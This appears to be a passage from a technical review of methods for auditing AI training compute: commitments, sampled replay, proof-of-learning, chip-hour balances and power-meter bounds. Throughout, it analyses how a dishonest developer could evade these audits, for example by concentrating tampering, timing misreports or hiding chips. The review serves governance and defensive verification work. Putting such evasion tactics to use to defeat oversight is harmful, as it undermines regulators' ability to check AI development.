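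*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds an entry to the chain at every training step. Each entry contains a hash of the data used and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. After the entry is added, a calculation based on it selects the step for recomputation about 1% of the time. The calculation includes a secret value that the developer never sees, to prevent the developer from adjusting an entry until its step isn't selected. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with this method.

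The secret value sits inside a scrambled program on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot extract the value or imitate the program. That seems reasonable for their main use, a public leaderboard of research models, but it would be a bold assumption to make about a government.

### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how commitments could fit into a full system of inspections. The scheme treats the developer as a covert party and has four steps:

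1. Firmware on each chip interrupts the chip's work at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example. It copies the weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage and saves a hash of them where only the firmware can write.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run and gives the auditor hashes of it.
3. The auditor picks chips at random from a directory of who owns which chip. Inspectors check each one's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
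4. For each stored hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides test it on a computer cluster that both trust, so the auditor never handles the data.

The interruptions must be random because a developer that knew the times could swap in harmless weights just before each one. A chip holds only a fragment of a large model, but even a fragment contains millions of numbers that depend on the whole history of the run. Shavit therefore expects it to be very hard for a developer to construct a second, innocent-looking transcript that leads to the same fragment.

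Shavit suggests making transcripts even harder to fake by having the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts. The developer then can't tailor a false transcript to a snapshot, because the snapshot doesn't exist yet. It is unclear how to extend this to reinforcement learning in which the training data depend on what the model does during the run.

The number of inspections depends on how large a run the auditor wants to catch. For a developer with 100,000 H100 chips and a limit of 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP, close to the EU threshold, Shavit calculates that 771 chip inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a violation. For a limit of 1.27×10²⁶ FLOP, 60 a year are enough, because a larger run has to occupy more of the chips. These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation, since the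 developer could have stopped there.

The scheme was incomplete in 2023. Nobody had a provably secure way to tell a genuine transcript from a forged one, and the firmware could not reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most verification methods needed years of research before use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates Shavit's snapshots as requiring research and development.

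### A small working system

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a working but much more modest system. A user uploads a dataset, a model and some settings, and the platform does the training itself. It hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a record that links them. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature and compare a file with its hash. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes, and the checks reliably detected altered files.

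The record is credible because the developer never controls the machine that produces it. To preserve that separation, the platform doesn't let users run their own code, and it supports only simple classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow. A single key signs everything, so anyone who stole it could forge any record. Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the system on one consumer graphics card and call it a proof of concept. A frontier developer writes its own training code and often owns the chips, so no neutral platform is there to record the training.

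### Committed records can still be false

A hash chain, like a Merkle root, can't show that the records were true to begin with. A developer could invent 68 days of scheduler logs and a plausible loss curve, send the auditor a hash every evening, and pass every check on the chain.

Statistical tests may not expose invented records. Nguyen and colleagues faked parts of training runs by repeating genuine statistics with a little noise added, then tried three detectors that scored runs by how unusual they looked. Given one fake run and one honest run, the detectors scored the fake as more unusual at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

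Under the protocol as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, a developer could also commit to genuine records of an honest run but submit a model from a different run. To prevent this, an auditor would check that the weights at the end of each segment match those at the start of the next, and that the final weights match those of the submitted model.

Some of the evidence therefore has to come from outside the developer's control. In Shavit's scheme it comes from the chips, and in AIBoMGen it comes from the platform. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes tapping the data centre's network and recomputing a random sample of the committed work. The design would tie each piece of work to the hardware that did it and the time it ran.

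### How many records to open

Suppose a share p of the records is false, and the auditor opens k of them, drawing each at random from the whole set. One draw misses the false records with probability 1 − p. All k draws miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The formula treats the draws as independent. An auditor that never opens the same record twice does slightly better. If 1% of the records are false, 299 draws find at least one with 95% probability:

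1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

If only 0.1% are false, the auditor needs about ten times as many. With 3,200 draws the probability is 96%:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The size of the run doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 draws work as well for ten million steps as for a hundred thousand. But if the developer has altered a single step in a million-step run, 299 draws have only a 0.03% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to open 950,000 steps.

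Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on networks with up to 500,000 parameters by recomputing ten randomly chosen segments of each run. When 10% of a run was fake, the formula predicted that about 35% of runs would pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of network. When 30% was fake, it predicted 3%, and 2% to 4% passed. The formula assumes that an auditor recognises a false record on opening it, but one run passed even though the auditor had drawn a partly fake segment, because 35 of the segment's 50 steps were genuine and the error stayed within the tolerance.

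Sampling is well suited to checking a compute total. A developer that declares 0.9×10²⁵ FLOP for a run that took 1.2×10²⁵ has to hide a quarter of the work. If it spreads the lie evenly over its records, 11 random draws expose it with 96% probability. One false step in a million makes no practical difference to the total, but it could matter a great deal under a rule about what the model learned, for example if it planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In the runs that Nguyen and colleagues studied, an auditor would catch tampering with one segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

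When an auditor recomputes a fixed share of the steps, as Liu and Sharma do, the chance of detecting tampering depends on how many steps the developer altered. An auditor who checks 1% of steps has a 95% chance of catching a developer that altered 299 steps, regardless of the run's length. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any data tampering large enough to affect the model, but they spread the tampering evenly over the run. A developer that concentrated it in five steps would face only a 5% chance of detection.

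A developer can also put a large lie about compute in a single record. If one scheduler entry covers the whole 16,384-chip job, changing that entry falsifies the entire total, and an auditor that samples entries with equal probability may never open it. Giving larger jobs a higher chance of selection helps only if the sizes come from a source other than the log, since a job the developer has understated looks small. A better method is to pick a chip and an hour at random from an independent inventory and ask what that chip was doing. Every chip-hour then has the same chance of selection, including those missing from the log. Shavit's scheme samples chips for a similar reason.

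A detection chance well below 95% may deter a covert developer. Ten draws catch a run that is 10% fake about 65% of the time, so a penalty of just over half the potential gain is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Su and colleagues collect the penalty from a deposit that the provider pays in advance. The deposit has to cover the computing cost saved by cheating, the auditors' pay and any private benefit the provider would get from the altered model.

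### When to audit

A developer that reports every few months can adapt to the audit timetable as well as to the sample. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate this in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, where a company reports a figure to a regulator in each of 12 rounds. The auditor first commits to a policy for choosing which rounds to check, and the company then commits to a way of reporting. The set-up resembles a repeated game, but they assign no payoffs and don't work out either side's best strategy. They based the simulation on EU rules for online platforms and used invented data.

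In one simulation, the company overstates its figure by five percentage points whenever it expects no audit. If it knows the timetable, the auditor never catches it under any of the five audit policies. Under one of these policies, the auditor checks every round after finding a suspicious gap, but never finds the first gap. If the auditor instead picks four of the 12 rounds at random and keeps them private, a company that always overstates is caught in all 30 simulated runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. A company that guesses four rounds and is honest in those is also caught in every run. It escapes only if its guess is exactly right, and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12.

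Neither of these companies waits for the audits to run out. A company that knows there will be exactly four audits can report honestly until the fourth is over and then report whatever it likes. At least one round remains after that two times out of three, and the average is 1.6 rounds. Fixing the number of audits causes the same problem here as in the SciCheck draws.

*Statistical Constraints* (2014) recommends inspection plans in which the chance of an inspection never depends on how many have already happened. In the 12-round example, the auditor could decide each round separately, with a one-in-three chance of an audit. That still gives four audits on average, but there is always a chance that the next round will be audited. The drawback is an unpredictable workload, including a 0.8% chance of no audits at all.

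An auditor who checks every round can still miss a false report if it is based on too little data. When the company in Burnat and Davidson's example bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, the auditor's margin for random error grows from 3.1 to 9.8 percentage points, and the five-point overstatement passes every time. A rule that flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases catches it at the first audit. A developer could similarly make misreported compute harder to detect by supplying only rough averages for a whole cluster, so the parties should agree on how detailed the records must be before training starts.

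Commitments make the timing of audits less important, because an auditor that arrives in March can sample records that the developer committed to in January, so behaving well only during audits no longer helps the developer. But the auditor can open old records only if the developer still has them, and Shavit notes that a single checkpoint can take terabytes. The rules need to say how long the developer must keep its data, and every stretch of training should have some chance of being audited before that period ends.

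## Re-running parts of the declared training run

Opening a committed record tells the auditor what the developer wrote down, but not whether it happened. Replay tests that directly: the auditor repeats a short stretch of the declared training on other chips and checks whether it reaches the weights that the developer recorded. To replay one segment, the auditor:

1. loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment and checks its hash against the developer's commitment
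2. loads the segment's training data in the declared order, with the code, settings and random seeds
3. runs the declared number of training steps
4. measures the distance between the weights it reaches and the recorded ones
5. accepts the segment if the distance is within an agreed tolerance.

The checkpoint has to contain more than the weights. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter, and each update depends on them. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which tests replay on the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, also saves the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators and the position in the dataset. In the paper, the auditor drew ten steps to check, passed the first seven and stopped at the eighth. By then it had replayed 34 steps, partly because it also checked the steps leading up to the ones it drew.

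In *SciCheck*, the auditor divides the gap between the replayed and recorded weights by the distance the segment moved the weights, because a fixed tolerance would be too strict for some segments and too loose for others. Suppose a segment moved the weights 10 units and the replay ended 0.3 units from the recorded result. The relative error is 3%. If the segment had moved the weights only half a unit, the same gap would be an alarming 60%.

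When the sampled segments match, the auditor has good evidence for the declared numbers of steps and tokens, and therefore for the total compute of 6 × parameters × tokens. Replaying 0.1% of the 68-day Llama run would take about 26,600 chip-hours, or a little over four days on 256 H100s. The auditor also needs enough chips to hold the model. At 4 bytes per number, the 405 billion weights and Adam's two averages for each weight take up 4.9 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 61 H100s.

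### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned replay into a formal protocol. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work that a model's owner had farmed out to other people's computers. A proof of learning consists of four ordered lists: the weights saved at regular intervals, the data points used at each step, hashes of those data points, and settings such as the learning rate. It should also satisfy, on average,

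cost of checking ≤ cost of training ≤ cost of forging

The auditor first checks the initial weights. If the developer says they were random, the auditor uses a statistical test to check that they look like a draw from the declared distribution. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. The auditor then replays the segments in each epoch that moved the weights furthest, because honest updates tend to be small and a forger's errors should be easiest to see in large updates.

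The cost condition makes sense for theft, since nobody gains by spending more on a forgery than it would cost to train the model. It suits a compute audit poorly, because a developer has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay more to hide part of it.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reported that forged records could pass the early schemes' checks. Later work therefore changed what the developer has to commit to in advance and what the auditor tests.

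### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) gave a stricter definition of a proof of training data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The auditor must accept an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject any transcript that names a dataset other than the one used with probability at least 1 − δ₂, even if the forger uses as much computing as is feasible. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. They did not prove that their methods meet this definition, and they describe the methods as a toolkit of heuristics.

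Under this definition, the developer must not be able to find a second dataset such that honest training on it would have produced the same weights, and the auditor must be able to recognise checkpoints that did not come from the declared training.

For the first requirement, the developer derives its random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the data points, and r is a 32-bit number the developer picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document gives a new seed, which changes both, so a developer cannot adjust a false dataset to fit checkpoints it already has. The method also works if the data arrives in large batches, with a new seed for each, but not for reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training.

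The second requirement uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. In terms of the loss, or prediction error, on a data point d,

memorisation of d = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, memorisation of the data used between two checkpoints peaked at the second checkpoint, then faded. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. It was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the updates shrink. Invented checkpoints did not show the peak, even when the auditor tested only 1% of the data.

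The test can also estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The auditor measures how much the model's memorisation of held-out passages rose over a segment, and sets a cutoff that the lowest 10% fall below. Passages that the developer never used should also fall below it about 10% of the time. If 4% of the passages declared for the segment do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of them. In experiments that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data, this estimate consistently distinguished the altered segments from honest ones.

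These tests and the seed check use 1.3% of the original training compute. For the Llama run, that would be about 346,000 chip-hours, 13 times as much as replaying a thousandth of the run. But the tests cover every segment, so the auditor can use them to pick suspicious segments for replay, which is more reliable.

However, an auditor cannot test for memorisation of data it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from a collection of computer code, and the memorisation test did not detect the additions. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and replay confirmed the discrepancy. A modest addition to a few segments would still go undetected, which again matters more for finding a backdoor than for checking total compute.

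### Checking a run without its data

Both protocols require the developer to show its training data. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that avoids this. The auditor receives the checkpoints and the training program, then constructs artificial data, adjusting it until training on it moves the model from one checkpoint to roughly the next. The auditor then trains new models on the artificial data and measures their accuracy on a small set of genuine test examples. If the record is honest, the artificial data should resemble the real training data and the new models should be accurate.

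The scheme withstood the attacks that had defeated earlier ones, and its advantage grew with the size of the model and the complexity of the dataset. But Chang and colleagues designed it to settle ownership disputes, in which several parties claim the same model and the one whose record gives the highest accuracy wins. A compute audit has only one claimant, so the auditor would need a fixed pass mark. Like Jia and colleagues, they also assume that a forger wants to use fewer resources than honest training would. Their auditor is an honest institution, such as a patent office or a court, and still sees the weights.

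### Why honest runs differ

Replay needs a tolerance because two runs with the same data, code and seed usually end with slightly different weights. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, adding the first 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

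A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for most AI training, splits each long sum among thousands of parallel threads. Different models of GPU split it differently, and even on one chip the order of addition can depend on which thread finishes first. Each training step builds on the previous one, so differences in the results grow.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different hardware. Many software frameworks have a deterministic mode, but it guarantees identical results only on the same type of machine, so it doesn't help an auditor with different chips.

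Any tolerance wide enough to allow these honest differences also allows small dishonest ones. Researchers have tried to remove the honest differences and to measure them more precisely.

### Making replay exact

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes the first approach, in which the developer does its arithmetic in a 64-bit format and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Differences between chips affect only the last of the 64 bits, so rounding removes nearly all of these differences.

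Rounding doesn't make two chips' results match if they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 rounds to 2, but 2.5001 rounds to 3. The developer keeps a log of which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice when its own result is close to the boundary. With this log, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights when training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

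Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the model each time. Fewer than one logged value in ten million made a difference, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

The log would be far too large for a frontier model. Each GPT-2 step processed 512 tokens, so the log used about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, logging the 15.6 trillion tokens of the Llama run would take around 600 petabytes, and a larger model has more values to log for each token.

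The log also gives a dishonest developer a little freedom to choose the rounding direction wherever the auditor's result is near a boundary. With n such cases, there are 2ⁿ possible models. All of them come from the declared data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues doubt that a developer could use this freedom to plant a chosen behaviour, though they leave a full analysis to future work.

In their protocol, the auditor repeats the whole run and compares hashes of the weights with the developer's. If the hashes differ, the two parties search for the first step where they disagree. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Rounding logs should also work for sampled segments if the developer keeps the checkpoints as well as their hashes.

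Donaghy and colleagues instead fixed the order of every operation. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s. Anyone can replay one of its roughly 81,000 training steps on a single device, including an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and should get exactly the same bits. The software does the work of all 48 chips one after another and adds their results in the original order.

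This made training about five times slower than with standard software. The run achieved only about 5% utilisation, so an auditor using the hardware formula would overstate its compute fourfold even if it assumed 20%, the bottom of the usual range.

Determinism on a single type of hardware adds much less overhead. *DASH* (2026) reports that determinism reduces speed by up to 37.9%, and presents a method that makes one of the slowest parts of deterministic training up to 1.28 times faster. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is deterministic from end to end. An auditor with the same chips and software could demand an exact match from such a developer. *CertiSum* (2026) reports identical results across different platforms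 and ways of dividing the work, using a 4-bit number format.

### Measuring the honest differences

OVIG, Su and colleagues' system for checking outsourced training, is designed to allow for differences between honest runs and to learn what those differences look like. It applies to post-training, in which a company adapts an existing model. The customer publishes the task, the provider trains the model and commits to its checkpoints, and a committee replays randomly chosen segments.

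The committee calculates gradients at both the replayed and the recorded end of a segment, using the same data. Gradients show how the next update would change each weight. The committee then compares the whole spread of differences between the two sets, from the smallest to the largest, with limits measured beforehand on honest runs. It checks the whole spread because an average could hide a large change to a few weights. Su and colleagues measured the limits on ten types of GPU and tripled them for safety.

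They tested four ways for a provider to depart from the task: leaving out a tenth of the data in a step, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision and altering the inputs. The committee's test rejected every affected segment. They also simulated a provider that knew the test's limits and tampered as much as it could within them, trying to change 100 chosen predictions of a 4-billion-parameter model. With segments of 2,000 steps, the provider changed none of them. When the test used the distance between weights instead, as in proof-of-learning, the provider changed all 100.

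Longer segments require fewer stored checkpoints. Lengthening each segment from one step to 2,000 reduced storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. Having a committee of five replay 5% of the segments added 14.3% to the computation. These figures are for a modelled run of a million steps that adjusts only 25 million of the model's parameters, so they are a poor guide to the storage and computation needed to check a frontier model trained from scratch.

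The limits have to suit the task. In most tests they rejected at most 0.1% of honest segments, but limits measured on a mathematics dataset rejected 1.1% of honest segments from a general dataset. The provider loses its payment if any sampled segment fails. With 25 sampled segments, and assuming the errors are independent, an honest provider would lose its payment about 24% of the time at the 1.1% rejection rate and 2.5% of the time at the 0.1% rate.

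Su and colleagues assume that a majority of the committee is honest and that whoever measured the limits did so honestly. Each committee member receives the checkpoints and data it needs for replay, and OVIG does nothing to keep them private.

### Replay on the developer's own machine

The auditor sees much less in Training Witnesses, the system by Liu and Sharma that adds a record to a hash chain at every step. A program on the developer's machine replays steps during training, instead of an auditor replaying them afterwards. It selects 1% of the steps and, for each one, restores the earlier state, repeats the update and compares the results. The auditor then checks the resulting certificate, and this takes much less computation than training.

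Between replays, the program fingerprints the weights by projecting them onto fixed random directions and hashing the result. A false update either changes the fingerprint or must alter so many weights that a replay would probably expose it. Liu and Sharma tried to make harmful changes to a 100-million-parameter model while preserving its fingerprint, and their check detected every attempt.

The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On two H100s, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The chips spent part of the run waiting for each other, which left time for the extra copying.

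Those figures are for the version with the scrambled program, or attestor, which is secure only if the developer cannot break it. The formal security proof instead assumes a slower cryptographic guarantee that the attestor ran correctly, so it does not cover the version with low overhead.

Liu and Sharma treat the auditor as trusted and give it the initial weights and training state. The auditor also needs the final weights to confirm that the certificate belongs to the right model. The training code stays private, but the certificate contains hashes of short stretches of the training text, so anyone can check whether a particular passage was used. A curious auditor could use these hashes to check for any text it already has, such as a publisher's archive.

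### What replay reveals to the auditor

The schemes differ in who does the replay, but nearly all require an auditor that the developer can trust with its secrets.

| Scheme | Who repeats the training | What the auditor sees | Assumption about the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Auditor, in part | Checkpoints, settings, and data on request | Honest and trusted |
| Choi and colleagues | Auditor, in part | Checkpoints, data and code | Trusted to keep them secret |
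| Srivastava and colleagues | Auditor, in full | Weights, data, settings and rounding log | At least one of several is honest; all are trusted with the model |
| Chang and colleagues | Auditor, on artificial data | Checkpoints and training program | Honest |
| Su and colleagues | Committee, in part | Checkpoints, data and settings | Most members are honest |
| Liu and Sharma | Program on the developer's machine, in part | Certificate, initial and final weights | Trusted |
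| Donaghy and colleagues | Anyone, step by step | Everything, because it is all public | None about any single auditor |

Plain replay guards against a lying developer, but it exposes an honest developer's weights, data and code to the auditor. Even an honest-but-curious auditor can study all three without breaking any rules, because it needs them to re-run the training. Jia and colleagues have the developer encrypt its proof with the auditor's key, so the encryption keeps out only third parties.

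Checking a small sample limits the exposure less than it might seem to. If the auditor replays a random share c of each epoch, and the run has E epochs, the expected share of the dataset it sees is

1 − (1 − c)ᴱ

With c = 5%, the auditor sees 5% of the data after one epoch but 40% after ten. Large language models are usually trained on most of their data only once or a few times, so the auditor sees less of it.

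Sampling does even less to protect the weights, because one checkpoint contains the whole model at that moment. Opening 299 random segments gives an auditor a 95% chance of catching a run that is 1% false. On average, the latest of these segments will start within about the last 0.3% of training, so even an honest auditor that follows the sampling rules exactly would end up with a copy of the nearly finished model.

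The developer could avoid this by having the replay done somewhere the auditor cannot take anything away from, such as inside protected hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest using an isolated cluster that both sides trust and sending only hashes to the auditor. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the work needed before states could rely on replay. They also want better tests for code and data designed to fool a partial replay, since an auditor that never sees the files cannot check them by eye.

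## Looking for computing that the logs leave out

Replay and sampling both start from the developer's records, so even a perfect check of the declared runs can't find a run that has no record. To find one, the auditor has to start from the chips and determine what each was doing.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the audit into two parts, much as Baker and colleagues do. The auditor checks that the computing it can see was used as the developer says, and that the developer has no computing elsewhere. The audit fails if the developer successfully cheats on either part.

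### Balancing the chip-hours

Both checks fit into a single balance, much like the one a warehouse draws up for its stock:

chips owned or rented × hours = training + research + serving customers + idle time + unexplained remainder

The left side comes from an inventory of chips. The developer's logs supply the first four terms on the right, and subtracting those terms from the left side gives the remainder.

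Take a fictional developer with 100,000 H100s. Over a 90-day quarter they provide 216 million chip-hours, which the developer accounts for as follows:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 58 | 26.9% |
| Research experiments | 70 | 32.4% |
| Serving customers | 62 | 28.7% |
| Idle time | 15 | 6.9% |
| Unexplained remainder | 11 | 5.1% |

An unexplained 5% of the fleet's chip-hours could hide a training run well above the EU threshold. That 5% is 11 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Reaching the threshold takes only 7 million chip-hours, or 3.3% of the fleet's total. The whole 68-day Llama run, at 26.6 million chip-hours, would take up 12%.

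This problem gets worse as the fleet grows. With a million chips, a 1% error comes to 21.6 million chip-hours a quarter, about four fifths of the Llama run. An auditor would need to account for all but 0.3% of the chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in such a fleet.

Small mistakes in the other rows can also change the remainder a lot, because it is a small number left after subtracting large ones. If the developer's figure for serving customers is off by up to 10% in either direction, the true remainder could be between about 5 and 17 million chip-hours. Some of the remainder will have innocent causes, such as jobs that crashed before writing their logs.

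A remainder of zero proves little, since a developer can reach it by overstating another row. Idle time is the hardest row to check from records because an idle chip produces nothing for an auditor to examine. Customer traffic is easier to check because the auditor can compare the logs with customers' bills.

The balance works only if the inventory is complete. If the developer leaves 3,250 chips off the list and runs them all quarter, it gets its 7 million chip-hours, and the two sides still match because the omission lowers both equally.

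### Dean and Larsen's proposal

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could fill in the right side of the balance and have someone check it. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to slow down by moving computing away from research that makes models more capable, and a company that did this would need evidence to convince others. Their procedure has four steps.

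In the first step, the company logs all its computing in one database. Every entry gives the GPU-hours used, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Who ran it | What it involved | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
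| Internal use of models | Access key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training; research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript | Workloads it monitors |

AI agents now launch jobs themselves, so an auditor may need the links to trace a chain of jobs back to a person or project. The field for work that feeds into training would also help calculate total compute under the Commission's rules, which count the compute used to generate training data privately. The database omits transcripts that a customer's contract forbids the company to keep, so for that traffic an auditor has to work from the amount of text and the model used.

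In the second step, the company uses the entries to work out how its computing is divided among different uses. It converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Then AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the work into what Dean and Larsen call capabilities and non-capabilities. Anything that makes models even slightly more capable counts as capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that the distinction is hard to define precisely. The company estimates idle time separately, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that it hasn't switched on. In their example, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle.

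The company then publishes the allocation, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, the conversion ratios for its chips, the discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It also describes a sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of the computing in that category were really capabilities work, the sampling formula used for committed records gives a 96% chance that 30 draws would include at least one such project. Somebody would still have to recognise it from a description the company wrote.

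Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to appear in a document where false statements are punishable. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. Executives might still lie, or staff might hide work from them. Dean and Larsen worry most about work done on outside computing and research under the wrong label, both of which can happen without anyone explicitly lying. They therefore want each report to state outright that the company is doing neither. A chief executive who has to sign that statement has a good reason to check it internally first.

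The last step is verification by a third-party auditor. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. That figure is a projection for a proposed audit, not a measurement from a real fleet, and it depends on companies accepting the extra measures. In the copy of the proposal on their blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

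An error of 6% would be small enough for their purpose, because their example cuts capabilities research from 64% of computing to 19%, a change an auditor could hardly miss. But the same error is too large for enforcing a threshold on individual models. In the fictional fleet, 6% is 13 million chip-hours a quarter, about half the Llama run. That is equivalent to 6,000 chips running continuously, which at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven weeks. A hidden run of that size, spread over four fortnightly reports, would stay within the accepted error in each one.

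Showing the database to an outsider would also reveal every experiment the company is running, how much it is spending on each, who works on it, and the text of customers' conversations. An honest-but-curious auditor could learn the company's research strategy from the GPU-hours column alone. The published percentages reveal far less, although competitors would still learn how the company divides its resources.

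### What a power meter can bound

Every entry in such a database comes from the developer's own systems. A meter on a data centre's power supply is independent of those systems. Every operation a chip performs uses some energy, so the metered energy use should put an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight that limit is.

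The energy per operation varies, so an auditor who reads only the meter can't tell a few operations that each use a lot of energy from many that each use little. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, the number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a further factor of almost two.

Suppose the developer declares some number of operations. The auditor has to accept any energy reading that those operations could honestly have produced, including the highest. If they actually cost less, the difference is available for hidden work:

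hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Overhead is the power a chip draws whether or not it is computing. It ranged from 63 watts on a cold chip to 96 watts on one that had just finished heavy work. Kimpson and colleagues widened this range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error.

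They assume that the auditor has confirmed the declared work and its 16-bit number format by some other means, such as replay. The energy per declared operation then lies between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden operation costs at least 0.51. If the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, the hidden work can be as much as

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

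where 0.26 is the contribution from the overhead. The unit is everything the chip could do in the period, at peak speed and in the declared format. The answer can exceed 1 because 8-bit arithmetic runs at twice the peak speed of 16-bit. The hidden work also has to fit into the 58% of the time that is left, and at double speed that again gives 1.16. With more declared work there is less room on the chip, and with less there is less energy to hide behind, so this is the worst case.

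That figure may be too pessimistic, because a single schedule may not be able to combine all the conditions that favour the cheater. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran test workloads designed to draw the same energy as honest ones. These hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16, and the meter by itself is a weak check even at the low end of that range.

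An auditor can do better by combining it with other information. Each row of the table keeps the knowledge from the rows above:

| What the auditor knows besides the power reading | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy the declared work needs, measured by re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as a measured part of a language model | 0.071 |
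| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work narrows the range of energy that work could have used. Some uncertainty remains because the auditor's chips differ from the developer's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation, somewhat larger than the gap they found between A100s. If the two sides used chips from different manufacturers, the gap might be 0.2 picojoules and the limit would rise to about 0.54.

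The auditor also has to know the clock speed of the developer's chips. A chip running at a different speed needs a different voltage, which changes the energy per operation. Without this information the limit stays at about 1, so the re-run barely helps the auditor. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method for observing the clock that is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually work.

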